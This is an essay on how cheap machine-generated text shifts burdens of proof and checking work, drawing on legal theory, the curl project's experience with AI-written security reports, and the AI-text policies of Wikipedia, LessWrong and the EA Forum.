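# Burden of proof in disputes where one side argues with machine-generated text

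## What a burden of proof is and how cheap text affects it

A burden of proof is a rule about which side must support a disputed claim and will lose if that support falls short. Courts have the most elaborate versions, while journals, public offices, online forums and people arguing over dinner rely on looser ones. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, affect all of them because arguments now take very little effort to write, but a person may still need hours to read and check the result.

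*Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) describes a small civil case in which a woman seeks compensation for a dress she says she left with a dry cleaner. She no longer has the receipt, and the cleaner shows that his books contain no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner because the customer had to show that she had handed the dress over, so the missing evidence counts against her. Walton adds that she would have committed a fallacy if she had argued that the cleaner could not prove he never received it.

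Now suppose the customer has a chatbot write a twelve-page demand letter citing court decisions. She still has to prove that she handed over the dress. But the cleaner has to read twelve pages and look up the cases, and if she files the letter as a court complaint, he cannot safely ignore it. Such disputes raise three questions that people often confuse: who must prove the claim, who has to do the work of checking it, and who must show that a machine wrote the text.

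### The legal terms and their everyday counterparts

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the matter stays undecided. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a claim to be considered at all. In an American civil case, the plaintiff normally starts with both. In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education case excerpted in JURIST's *Special education burden of proof ruling [US SC]* (2005), the US Supreme Court restated the default rule that plaintiffs "bear the risk of failing to prove their claims", with exceptions. If a plaintiff produces too little evidence, the judge may direct a verdict on the issue instead of sending it to the jury, as the textbook *Understanding Evidence* explains under *§ 4.04 Burden of Production*. If the issue reaches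 the jury and the jury is left undecided, the plaintiff has met the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion.

The standard of proof is how convincing the case has to be. Most civil claims need a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), some need clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A lawyer's blog post, Schachtman Law's *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility*, illustrates how the standard and the burden work together. If the plaintiff's account has a 40% probability and the defendant's rival account has 30%, the plaintiff still loses. The defendant does not have to offer an account at all.

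A presumption is a rule for treating something as true until someone shows otherwise. Walton's example is a person who vanishes without word for more than seven years, whom the law presumes dead unless evidence of life turns up. A duty to respond is a recipient's obligation, by law or custom, to read, answer or rule on what someone submits. For example, a judge who has to rule on a motion has a duty to respond but no burden of proof.

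Everyday argument has much of this structure without the labels. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, take an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M is free to walk away. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money and B wins without saying anything, so the burden of persuasion lies on A. Silence is still risky for B, who cannot tell how weak an argument might be enough for M. In Walton and Macagno's continuation, A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise, B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A replies that many other experts agree. After each move, the other side has to judge whether leaving it unanswered would lose the argument. Legal scholars call this a tactical burden, and it passes back and forth while the burden of persuasion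 stays with A throughout.

### Whether one side may owe more proof than the other

There is a respectable argument that it is irrational to ask one arguer for more evidence than the other. Anyone who cares only about truth should believe a claim in proportion to the evidence, and evidence that makes the claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, answer the sceptic by distinguishing an attitudinal burden, which is a requirement to *possess* enough evidence for what one believes or does, from a dialectical burden, which is a requirement to *provide* evidence during a deliberation. They agree that attitudinal burdens are even so long as truth is the only aim. These burdens become uneven when people must act and one mistake would be worse than the other. A man about to clean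 the gutters needs good evidence that a borrowed ladder is safe before he climbs it, but needs none to stay on the ground. A driver at an unfamiliar fork, late for an appointment, needs equal evidence for left and right because either wrong turn would be equally bad.

Dialectical burdens are uneven far more often, even among people who only want the truth, because nobody has time to examine everything. Asking a stranger to prove that his name is Chris would be a waste of time. Someone who says the Crimean War was faked owes listeners some reason to take the idea seriously. A taxpayer holds the records of her own income, so she can produce them faster than the tax office can reconstruct them. These are rules of thumb, and Aijaz and colleagues allow for exceptions. For example, an outrageous rumour may spread so readily that it is sensible to rebut it at once, whoever strictly owes the proof.

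Walton similarly assigns the burden according to what each side is trying to do. Both sides have a burden of proof if both defend a thesis, but if one side only doubts, the other has the whole burden. The doubter can easily give up this advantage. Walton imagines a member of parliament asking why the government has made "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks, and a minister replying that the government is doing its best to be humane. The minister has accepted the description when he could have asked the questioner to justify it. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, compared this error to that of soldiers who leave a fort they could have held and are defeated in the open field.

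An economic argument supports the same default, though less directly. Hay argues in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* that if claimants know whether their claims are good, and every case goes to trial, nobody will bring a bad one. Requiring claimants to prove their case would then waste effort, so the burden should fall on defendants. Placing it on claimants makes sense only if they may be unsure of their own merits, or may hope for a settlement from someone who would rather pay than fight. Machine drafting plausibly makes unsure claimants more common, since people can now send a claim before they have worked out whether it is any good. That is a reason to keep the burden on claimants. However, Hay's model treats evidence as a single conclusive item, and a chatbot can write any amount about a missing receipt without supplying the receipt.

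Aijaz and colleagues measure the weight of a dialectical burden by the work needed to meet it, which depends partly on how easily a reasonably informed person could do so. On that account, a language model can lighten a claimant's burden without changing the standard of proof. It can also let a person meet the obligation to provide reasons without meeting the obligation to possess them, as when he hands over ten pages of supporting argument that he doesn't understand.

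### Claims are quicker to make than to refute

People have long complained that attack is easier than defence. Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), a Roman textbook on rhetoric, compares accusing to inflicting a wound and defending to healing one. Quintilian argues that a charge comes in one definite form, while a defender may have to deny it, justify the act, challenge the court's jurisdiction or plead for mercy. He adds that the prosecutor speaks from a text prepared at home, while the defender has to deal with surprises. Schachtman Law suggests that this is why most people find it natural to put the burden of proof on the accuser, without needing a theory of efficiency.

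In *Economic Sophisms* (1845), Frédéric Bastiat complained that his opponents in the dispute over free trade could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was only half true. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted the modern version on Twitter in 2013, after watching a political talk show. He wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The factor of ten is a figure of speech, and the gap can be far larger in individual cases. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video of COVID-19 claims that had taken its maker 15 minutes.

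A debater can exploit the gap by making so many weak claims at once that the opponent doesn't have time to correct them all. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this the Gish gallop in 1994, after the creationist Duane Gish. Written arguments have no debate timer, but a reader who has to deal with every point can still run short of working hours.

The asymmetry has exceptions. Some falsehoods can be refuted in a minute, as when a lawyer searches for a cited case and finds that it does not exist. Whately's advice is also a partial remedy, because a person who carries no burden can decline to refute forty claims and ask for proper support for one. This remedy worked better when support was laborious to write, because a claimant with a chatbot can answer the request with another ten pages.

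### A model of drafting and checking

An example with invented numbers shows what changes when drafting takes less time. A writer needs 10 hours to draft a submission, the recipient needs 2 hours to check it, and success is worth 20 hours of work to the writer. Drafting is worthwhile only if the chance of success times 20 hours exceeds 10 hours, so the writer submits only when that chance is above 50%. Hay applies the same inequality to litigants, who present evidence only if their chance of success times the stake exceeds the cost of presenting it.

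Now a language model cuts drafting time to 0.2 hours, or twelve minutes. The threshold falls to 0.2 divided by 20, or 1%. The recipient still needs the same amount of time to check the text, but that is now ten times as long as drafting takes, up from a fifth as long.

How this changes the recipient's total workload depends on how many people were holding back. For example, suppose there are a hundred potential writers, whose chances of success run evenly from 1% to 100%, and each submits once if the expected benefit outweighs the effort.

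| | Drafting takes 10 hours | Drafting takes 0.2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success needed | above 50% | above 1% |
| Writers who submit | 50 | 99 |
| Expected successes | about 38 | about 50 |
| Total drafting time | 500 hours | about 20 hours |
| Total checking time | 100 hours | 198 hours |

Total labour falls by almost two thirds, from 600 hours to about 218, and if the recipient judges correctly, about 13 sound claims succeed that nobody would have written before. On these numbers, faster drafting appears to benefit everyone except the recipient, whose share of the work rises from a sixth to nine tenths. The result is much worse if the hundred writers are joined by a thousand people who each have a 2% chance of success, and who would not have spent 10 hours on a claim but will spend twelve minutes. They add 2,000 hours of checking and about 20 successes, or 100 hours of checking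 per success.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Writers know their own chances, care only about time and lose nothing by failing, since there is no fee and no reputation at stake. The machine's draft is exactly as likely to succeed as the handwritten one. The recipient checks everything, always takes 2 hours, always gets the answer right and has no machine help. If software cut checking to 0.04 hours, the ratio of checking time to writing time would return to one fifth. The threshold would stay at 1%, however, because the writer doesn't count the recipient's time. A writer who spent 2 hours checking the draft before sending it would invest 2.2 hours in total and need an 11% chance of success. Proposals to shift work back to submitters aim to raise the threshold in a similar way.

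### When the cost moves to the recipient

The arithmetic doesn't change the burden of persuasion. The writer still has to convince the recipient, and a recipient who remains unconvinced still says no. The recipient spends extra hours only because the calculation assumes they check everything, and in practice people need a reason to do that. In Wigmore's example, M can stop listening to A at any moment and keep the money. If A sent a thousand machine-written pages on the merits of the property, M would only have to ignore them.

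A recipient is forced to spend time on an argument in two situations. The first is when the recipient has a duty to respond. An official who must answer every letter spends time even on the hopeless ones. The second is when a rule or custom treats silence as concession. A civil defendant is free to ignore a lawsuit, but the plaintiff will then ordinarily win by default, without having to prove anything. In other situations, a recipient may still choose to keep reading for fear of missing a true claim, but can stop when it no longer seems worthwhile.

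Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, worked out what can happen when a defendant who does not respond loses by default. In their example, a plaintiff can file a $1,000 claim for $25. The claim has a 1% chance of winning at trial, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $100, so the plaintiff would never go to trial. Defending costs the defendant $200. The plaintiff files and offers to settle for $180. The defendant can pay the $180, ignore the claim and lose $1,000, or spend $200 on a defence, at which point the plaintiff drops the case. Paying is cheapest, even though both sides know that the claim is nearly worthless, so the plaintiff, who bears the burden of persuasion throughout, collects $180 without having to meet it. With a claim this weak, filing is profitable whenever it costs less than the defence would and the defence costs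 less than the sum at stake.

In the example, filing already cost an eighth of what defending did, so the nuisance suit was profitable in 1985, and a chatbot that cut the $25 to $1 would hardly change the incentive. Cheaper drafting matters most where the work of writing was what held people back. The prospect of defence costs also helps plaintiffs with good claims to win settlements. Rosenberg and Shavell give a plaintiff a 70% chance of winning $300, with trial costs of $250. The expected award is $210, so going to trial would lose money, yet by filing this plaintiff can obtain a settlement of up to $200. If the loser pays the winner's expenses, a defendant can fight the 1% claim for nothing and the nuisance suit disappears, but so does any claim, however deserving, that its owner would not be willing to take to trial.

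### Why machine authorship does not settle the matter

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, no matter who or what wrote it. If the customer's twelve-page letter quotes a genuine receipt number, the cleaner owes her for the dress. Rejecting the letter because a chatbot wrote it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin.

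A text's origin can still be evidence about how far to trust it, though it does not show that the conclusion is false. If machine-drafted letters cite nonexistent cases or papers more often than other letters do, a reader has grounds to check the citations first, or to ask for copies of the sources before reading further. Authorship also matters where a reader would otherwise take the writer's word for something, a problem that forum rules address.

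Anyone who claims that a machine wrote a text bears, by default, the burden of persuasion on that claim. This burden is hard to meet because the drafts and the chat history are on the writer's computer. *§ 4.02 Allocation of Burdens* (2018), also from *Understanding Evidence*, lists possession of the evidence, policy and probabilities among the grounds on which courts allocate burdens. Possession is a reason to make the writer explain how the text was produced. Policy may be a reason not to, if honest writers would often find it hard to prove that they wrote their own sentences. Either way, deciding who must prove authorship would not settle whether the customer left the dress with the cleaner.

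## Security reports to the curl project

curl is a free program and code library for moving data over the internet. The Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. Phones, cars, televisions and online services all contain copies, perhaps thirty billion altogether, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. No company owns the project, and seven people make up its security team, most of them working on curl only part of the time.

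In April 2019, curl launched a bug bounty, an offer to pay anyone who reports a genuine security flaw. It ran through HackerOne, a website where outside researchers submit reports to software makers. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the programme had paid over $90,000 and uncovered 81 real vulnerabilities.

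The reporter bears the burden of persuasion, since nobody gets a reward until the team agrees that the flaw exists. Most reporters failed to meet it even in the programme's early years. Of the first 477 reports, the team confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities and 19.4% as ordinary bugs, and dismissed almost all the rest. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg wrote that the invalid reports were usually not a problem, because the worst ones took only minutes to reject. Long, plausible reports that turned out to be wrong took much longer.

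### Why the team cannot ignore a report

No law forces the maintainers to fix anything, but some of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases, and they all have the project's reputation to protect. They also can't keep a genuine flaw out of CVE, the public catalogue that security researchers use to number known vulnerabilities. If the curl team declines to number one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will do it, as Stenberg explains in a post published alongside *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

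Investigating a false report wastes an afternoon, but dismissing a true one could leave a vulnerability in billions of devices. Closing a report therefore needs more evidence than investigating it. In practice the team has a duty to respond, although much of that duty comes from conscience and custom.

### Falling quality and the disclosure question

An early machine-written report arrived in autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to announce a serious flaw. The reporter claimed that the details had already leaked, but the text mixed up facts from older flaws. The reporter said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that this admission made the report easier to judge.

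Later reports were harder to dismiss. In May 2025 someone claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

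That month, Stenberg added a compulsory question to the submission form: "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Anyone who answered yes could expect follow-up questions to test their understanding, and the team would immediately ban anyone who sent what it judged to be AI slop (worthless machine-written material). Willison (2025) reproduced the announcement, in which Stenberg also said that curl had still not received one valid report made with AI help.

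Asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Those who admitted it faced extra scrutiny, and the team had no certain way to tell when someone lied. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and HackerOne's reputation scores had the same weakness. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg also considered charging a fee that the project would refund for good reports. He expected it to reduce the number of reports, but thought it hostile for a project that wanted to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money.

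By July 2025 curl was receiving about two reports a week. Roughly a fifth were AI slop, and only 5% had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg added that human-written reports had also become worse, or at least that he could not always tell whether a human or an AI had written them.

Even if reporters had answered the disclosure question accurately, using their answers to reject AI-assisted reports would soon have excluded some of the best reports as well as the worst. In October 2025, Stenberg reported in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, that the maintainers had finished checking 809 possible problems flagged by the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, and the team fixed them. In mid-December, Stenberg wrote that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities curl was preparing to announce. The following week, the project received twelve submissions through HackerOne,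 and his team confirmed none of them.

The curl project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026, after receiving seven reports within 16 hours that month. According to It's FOSS (2026), some of the seven described actual bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg said ending the rewards was an attempt to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

### More reports, and better ones

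At the same time, curl moved its security reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg wrote in an email on 27 February 2026 that only eight reports had arrived there in about a month, one of them genuine. But GitHub had no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop, and the team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards. New reports started arriving there immediately.

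In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and almost all showed signs of AI use. In May, the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received over two months in 2024.

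In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, which makes 1.5 to 12 person-hours. If 5% of reports are genuine, the team has to check an average of 20 to find one vulnerability, which takes 30 to 240 person-hours. If 15% are genuine, it has to check between six and seven, which takes 10 to 80 person-hours. The table combines these figures with the number of reports arriving.

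| | First half of 2025 | Late spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 2 | about 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Person-hours per confirmed vulnerability | 30 to 240 | 10 to 80 |
| Person-hours per week | 3 to 24 | 10.5 to 84 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per year at this rate | about 5 | about 55 |

Finding each vulnerability takes the team a third as much work, but the weekly workload is three and a half times as great. Stenberg found that the volume of reports had doubled because he compared it with 2025 as a whole, and reports became more frequent during that year. Even that increase doubles the total work if the time per report stays the same.

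That last assumption is shaky. Stenberg made his estimate when most reports were bad, and a good report creates more work after it has been checked, because someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public warning. But reporters now often supply a working demonstration, which saves some of the checking. The table also doesn't count reports of ordinary bugs as useful. These made up about 43% of reports for much of 2026. Together with the confirmed vulnerabilities, that means well over half of all reports identified a real problem, compared with about 35% of the first 477.

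### Whether ending the reward made the difference

The end of the bounty may explain the recovery. People who wanted easy money had less reason to submit, and Stenberg wrote in an email of 13 March 2026 that no reporter had asked about the missing reward. The quiet month on GitHub also seems to fit this explanation.

But the project had stopped paying for reports and changed where people sent them at the same time. Some people may not have found the new address, and reports arrived as soon as HackerOne reopened, even though they were unpaid. Stenberg wrote that slop had also reached the GitHub inbox by 12 February, after the payments ended. At his talk that month, an audience member described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

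The number of good reports is stronger evidence for the rival explanation, that the AI tools improved. If people sending bad reports give up, the share of good reports rises, but the number of good reports stays the same. At curl the number rose too, from about five confirmed vulnerabilities a year to about 55 on the figures above. Removing the bounty is unlikely to have attracted so many more successful researchers. When a reader asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, writing as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. His poll was informal, but these projects are unlikely to have all dropped a bounty that winter.

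But better tools do not fully explain why the bad reports disappeared, because some programmes that paid for reports were still struggling with them. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites an announcement from Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, of new rules against AI slop in March 2026. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports, cites Google's decision to pause product vulnerability submissions to its open-source bounty on 1 October, which a news headline linked to a surge in AI spam. If better tools alone had eliminated slop, paying programmes should have benefited too. Most likely, better tools produced the extra good reports, while the end of the reward drove away some of the people sending bad ones, though curl's figures cannot show how many.

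### Too many good reports

The improvement did not reduce the team's workload. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week plus late evenings, wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time. In June he apologised to other contributors because security work had kept him from reviewing their changes. Reporters were meeting their burden of persuasion more often, but Stenberg noted in an April email that very few helped to fix what they had found. In the same email, he linked the trend to the decision by the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had sponsored curl's rewards, to pause its payouts.

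The maintainers then tried suspending their duty to respond. They accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, although a CVE rule requires an answer within 72 hours in some critical cases. No emergency followed, paying customers did not complain, and the maintainers caught up on neglected work. Stenberg said afterwards that he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, the AI company, reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. A malicious server could run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, though only under conditions very difficult to arrange. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The same report in July would have had to wait until August. The release, on 14 October, fixed twenty-two vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two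 pending curl vulnerabilities*.

Since then, curl has tried to share the work more widely. From 26 October, reporters have had to submit less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. In a guide for reporters, he asks for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a proposed fix, and a reproducer, which is code the team can run to trigger the problem.

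Asking for a reproducer is close to imposing a burden of production. The fake HTTP/3 report also included a demonstration, so someone has to run the code before it counts as evidence, but this can be much quicker than reading hundreds of lines of argument. Planning objections have no equivalent test. The guide does not require reporters to prove that they worked without AI. By autumn every report involved AI to some extent, and Stenberg wrote that how someone found a problem hardly matters to the team.

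In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described. Although 41 of the 45 findings were real, most concerned situations no user had ever run into. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

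## Discussion and editing rules at Wikipedia, LessWrong and the EA Forum

The curl team can often settle a dispute by running code, but Wikipedia editors and forum moderators deal mostly with prose, which someone has to read and compare with its sources. In 2025 and 2026, the people who run English Wikipedia, LessWrong and the EA Forum rewrote their rules on machine-written text. Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. LessWrong is a forum for long essays, many of them about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

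### Wikipedia's rules up to the 2026 ban

Long before chatbots arrived, Wikipedia explicitly placed the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores material. Its verifiability policy requires that editor to cite a reliable source that directly supports the material, so that readers can check it. Anyone may remove a statement that needs a citation and has none, without having to show that it is false.

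This rule is already enough to deal with unsourced machine text. Existing rules covered so many of the concerns about AI that Wikipedia did not write an all-purpose AI policy, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a page kept by volunteers who find and remove such text. But language models can supply citations too. An editor can quickly show that a cited book does not exist, but showing that a real book doesn't contain the claim takes longer, because someone has to find a copy and read the passage. The writer still bears the burden of persuasion, but whoever suspects the citation is wrong has to check it.

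Princeton researchers estimated in 2024 that about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles were made with AI. By August 2025, one volunteer who reviews new articles described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

Wikipedia editors added specific rules one at a time, including one for talk pages, where they argue about what an article should contain. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) quotes the January 2026 version, which lets editors strike out or collapse comments that are "obviously generated (not merely refined)" by a language model. They may also close a discussion that opened with such a comment, though it can reopen once a person makes the case in their own words. Wikipedians settle disputes by discussion, so an editor who ignores a long argument risks losing by default, but editors don't need to answer a comment that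 has been hidden.

Another rule, known as G15 and dating from August 2025, lets an administrator delete a page at once if it contains something that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as a chatbot's reply to its user ("Here is your article about..."), references that don't exist or nonsensical citations. Deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the change, that generating bogus content quickly is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

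A page full of em dashes and "moreover" is suspicious, but *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* notes that administrators cannot base a finding of AI authorship on such features alone. In effect, the administrator has to show from the page itself that nobody checked it. Invented references, for example, would count equally against a human writer.

In November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline, reproduced by Willison, against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Many regarded it as a placeholder, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). More than forty editors discussed a replacement, and the great majority supported it. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, it was accepted on 20 March 2026, after months in which reports about language models had overwhelmed editors.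 The new rule bans editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article text. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions: translating articles, and suggesting basic copyedits to an editor's own writing, provided a human reviews them and the model adds no content of its own.

Editors can still use AI to check articles. Bjork-James describes a test in which the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 to look for errors in each day's featured article. Over a month, GPT-5 flagged 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them.

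Before the ban, an editor who wanted to remove a well-cited paragraph had to find something wrong with it. Now the editor only has to show that a model wrote it. This saves the work of checking the sources, but anyone with the book could do that, whereas often only the person who added the paragraph knows whether a model wrote it.

### Presumptive removal

Under Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, which was in force by June 2026, volunteers don't have to determine whether a chatbot wrote each edit. Suppose an editor has added 300 paragraphs over two years, and other editors establish that a chatbot wrote many of them. Checking all 300 would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. Volunteers may instead remove the paragraphs without reviewing them.

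Three conditions must all hold. The first concerns the editor, who must fall into one of these groups:

- editors whom administrators have blocked for AI use
- inactive editors, meaning those with no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days
- editors who admit using AI and agree to a clean-up
- editors whose case has gone to a noticeboard, where others agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate

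If a block is still active, the editor must also have had time to appeal, usually about a week, and have no appeal pending. Finally, the contributions must match the timing and pattern of other edits that volunteers have judged very likely to be machine-written. Volunteers therefore have to work out when the editor started using AI. The guideline treats anything from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as very unlikely to be AI-generated.

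Once the conditions hold, any volunteer can undo the edits. The edit summary should link to the discussion that justified the removal and invite others to restore the text. If the suspected editor is the only significant contributor to an article, a volunteer can instead put a deletion notice on it. If nobody removes the notice within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions hold and deletes the article. Editors can ordinarily propose an article for this kind of deletion only once, but they can propose it repeatedly under the AI version.

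Anyone may restore removed text, but they take responsibility for it and must win agreement to include it. They must check that the sources are reliable and support the content, decide whether it belongs in the article, and fix its tone and any copyright problems. The same applies to someone who asks an administrator to restore a deleted article. Editors who repeatedly restore bad material can expect sanctions.

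Once an editor is shown to have a history of AI use, this procedure presumes that each of their edits breaks the rules. Wikipedia already had a similar procedure for suspected copyright violations. The AI version is unusual because an objector can get a paragraph restored without showing that a human wrote it, and showing that would not be enough. They must instead show that the paragraph meets Wikipedia's standards, which the verifiability policy already required of its author.

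If volunteers want to keep 30 of the 300 paragraphs, they spend 10 hours checking instead of 100. But accurate paragraphs disappear when nobody cares enough to save them, and five days is a short time for someone to notice a tag on an obscure article.

Since 24 September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned writers before they publish if they paste in text containing metadata from a major chatbot. The warning takes no time from other volunteers, but a writer can easily avoid it by removing the metadata.

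### LessWrong's labelled blocks

LessWrong's moderators began by asking authors to do more work. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from submitting any machine text. It allowed established users to do so if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, and left out anything they had not verified or did not understand. In 2024, the essayist Gwern had likewise proposed that a human improve any machine text before posting it to the site, unless the author was presenting it as a sample.

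The 2025 policy also suggested spending at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. In the earlier model, where drafting takes 12 minutes and success is worth 20 hours, the extra 20 minutes would raise the minimum chance of success that makes writing worthwhile from 1% to about 2.7%. Moderators could not see how long an author spent, but they could tell whether a post sounded like a chatbot, and the policy also prohibited the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this had amounted to a ban, and that they had enforced it fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else.

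LessWrong replaced its earlier LLM policy in 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors may now publish as much machine text as they like, but must put it in a labelled block that names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light edits, computer code, or human-written text based on facts and arguments that a model helped to find. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, said that revision becomes substantial somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row.

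Software scores the text outside the blocks and automatically rejects any post that scores above a threshold. When the moderators extended this check from newcomers to established users, they also lowered the threshold.

A label protects a post from the detector, but the moderators warned newcomers that they would probably not approve a post consisting largely of labelled blocks. The text inside a block differed from the rest mainly in its typeface, and several readers of the announcement could not tell where the sample block ended. Habryka had wanted the difference to be subtle because he thought a conspicuous label would discourage authors from using it.

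### The EA Forum's automatic labels

The EA Forum first tried disclosure. On 7 May 2026, in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) asked authors to disclose machine-written text at the top of a post. They rejected both a ban, which they called the authoritarian option, and the laissez-faire option of leaving everything to readers' votes. Tremlett acknowledged in the comments that he partly meant to add mild friction to using AI for final drafts.

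The disclosure requirement lasted eight weeks. Some authors who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort machine text under a notice claiming they had substantially edited it and endorsed it. These authors admitted some AI use but overstated their own contribution, whereas people reporting flaws to curl had stopped admitting AI use.

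Since 3 July, the forum has run every new post through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and labelled it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or left it unlabelled. The moderators use broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and they set the boundaries so that some posts containing a little machine text would go unlabelled. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation. Authors can also preview the label by saving a draft, which lets them contest a wrong label before anyone else sees it, but also lets them reword machine text until the label disappears.

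### The argument that machine text is not testimony

LessWrong's moderators gave a philosophical reason for their policy, drawing on TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot easily check most of what others tell them, including expert opinions and personal experiences, so they have to rely on the speaker's word.
2. Someone's word is worth relying on because that person believes the claim for reasons, puts some reputation behind it and can answer questions about it.
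3. As of 2025, no mind that does these things stands behind a language model's text.
4. So machine text cannot do the work of testimony. People should not publish it as though someone had written it, and readers have no obligation to respond to it.

On the duty to respond, TsviBT compares answering machine-generated text to chasing ghosts, because the reader puts in effort and no one at the other end has a view to defend or correct. In Aijaz and colleagues' terms, the person who posted the text has provided reasons but may not possess them.

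The third step is the most disputed, but the argument doesn't need it. TsviBT replies that even if language models have minds, their text is still not the testimony of the person who posted it. LessWrong's moderators adopted this weaker version. In their example, a reader asks why an author is so confident of some claim, and the author replies that they didn't write that sentence and, on reflection, are not that confident. One EA Forum commenter pointed out that human ghostwriting raises the same problem. Senior researchers sometimes talk through their ideas and leave junior colleagues to write them up.

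A person can adopt someone else's words. A witness may sign a statement that a lawyer drafted, and the court will treat it as the witness's evidence. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, asked LessWrong's moderators to accept an author's declaration that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but said that people, including established users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Authors could ask the moderators to check a draft and waive the label.

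TsviBT doubts that adopting a machine's text would often be worthwhile. If the text contains something surprising that the author has not investigated, they shouldn't post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The claim that they could write something better is the weak one, because some people understand a subject well but write badly or are writing in a foreign language.

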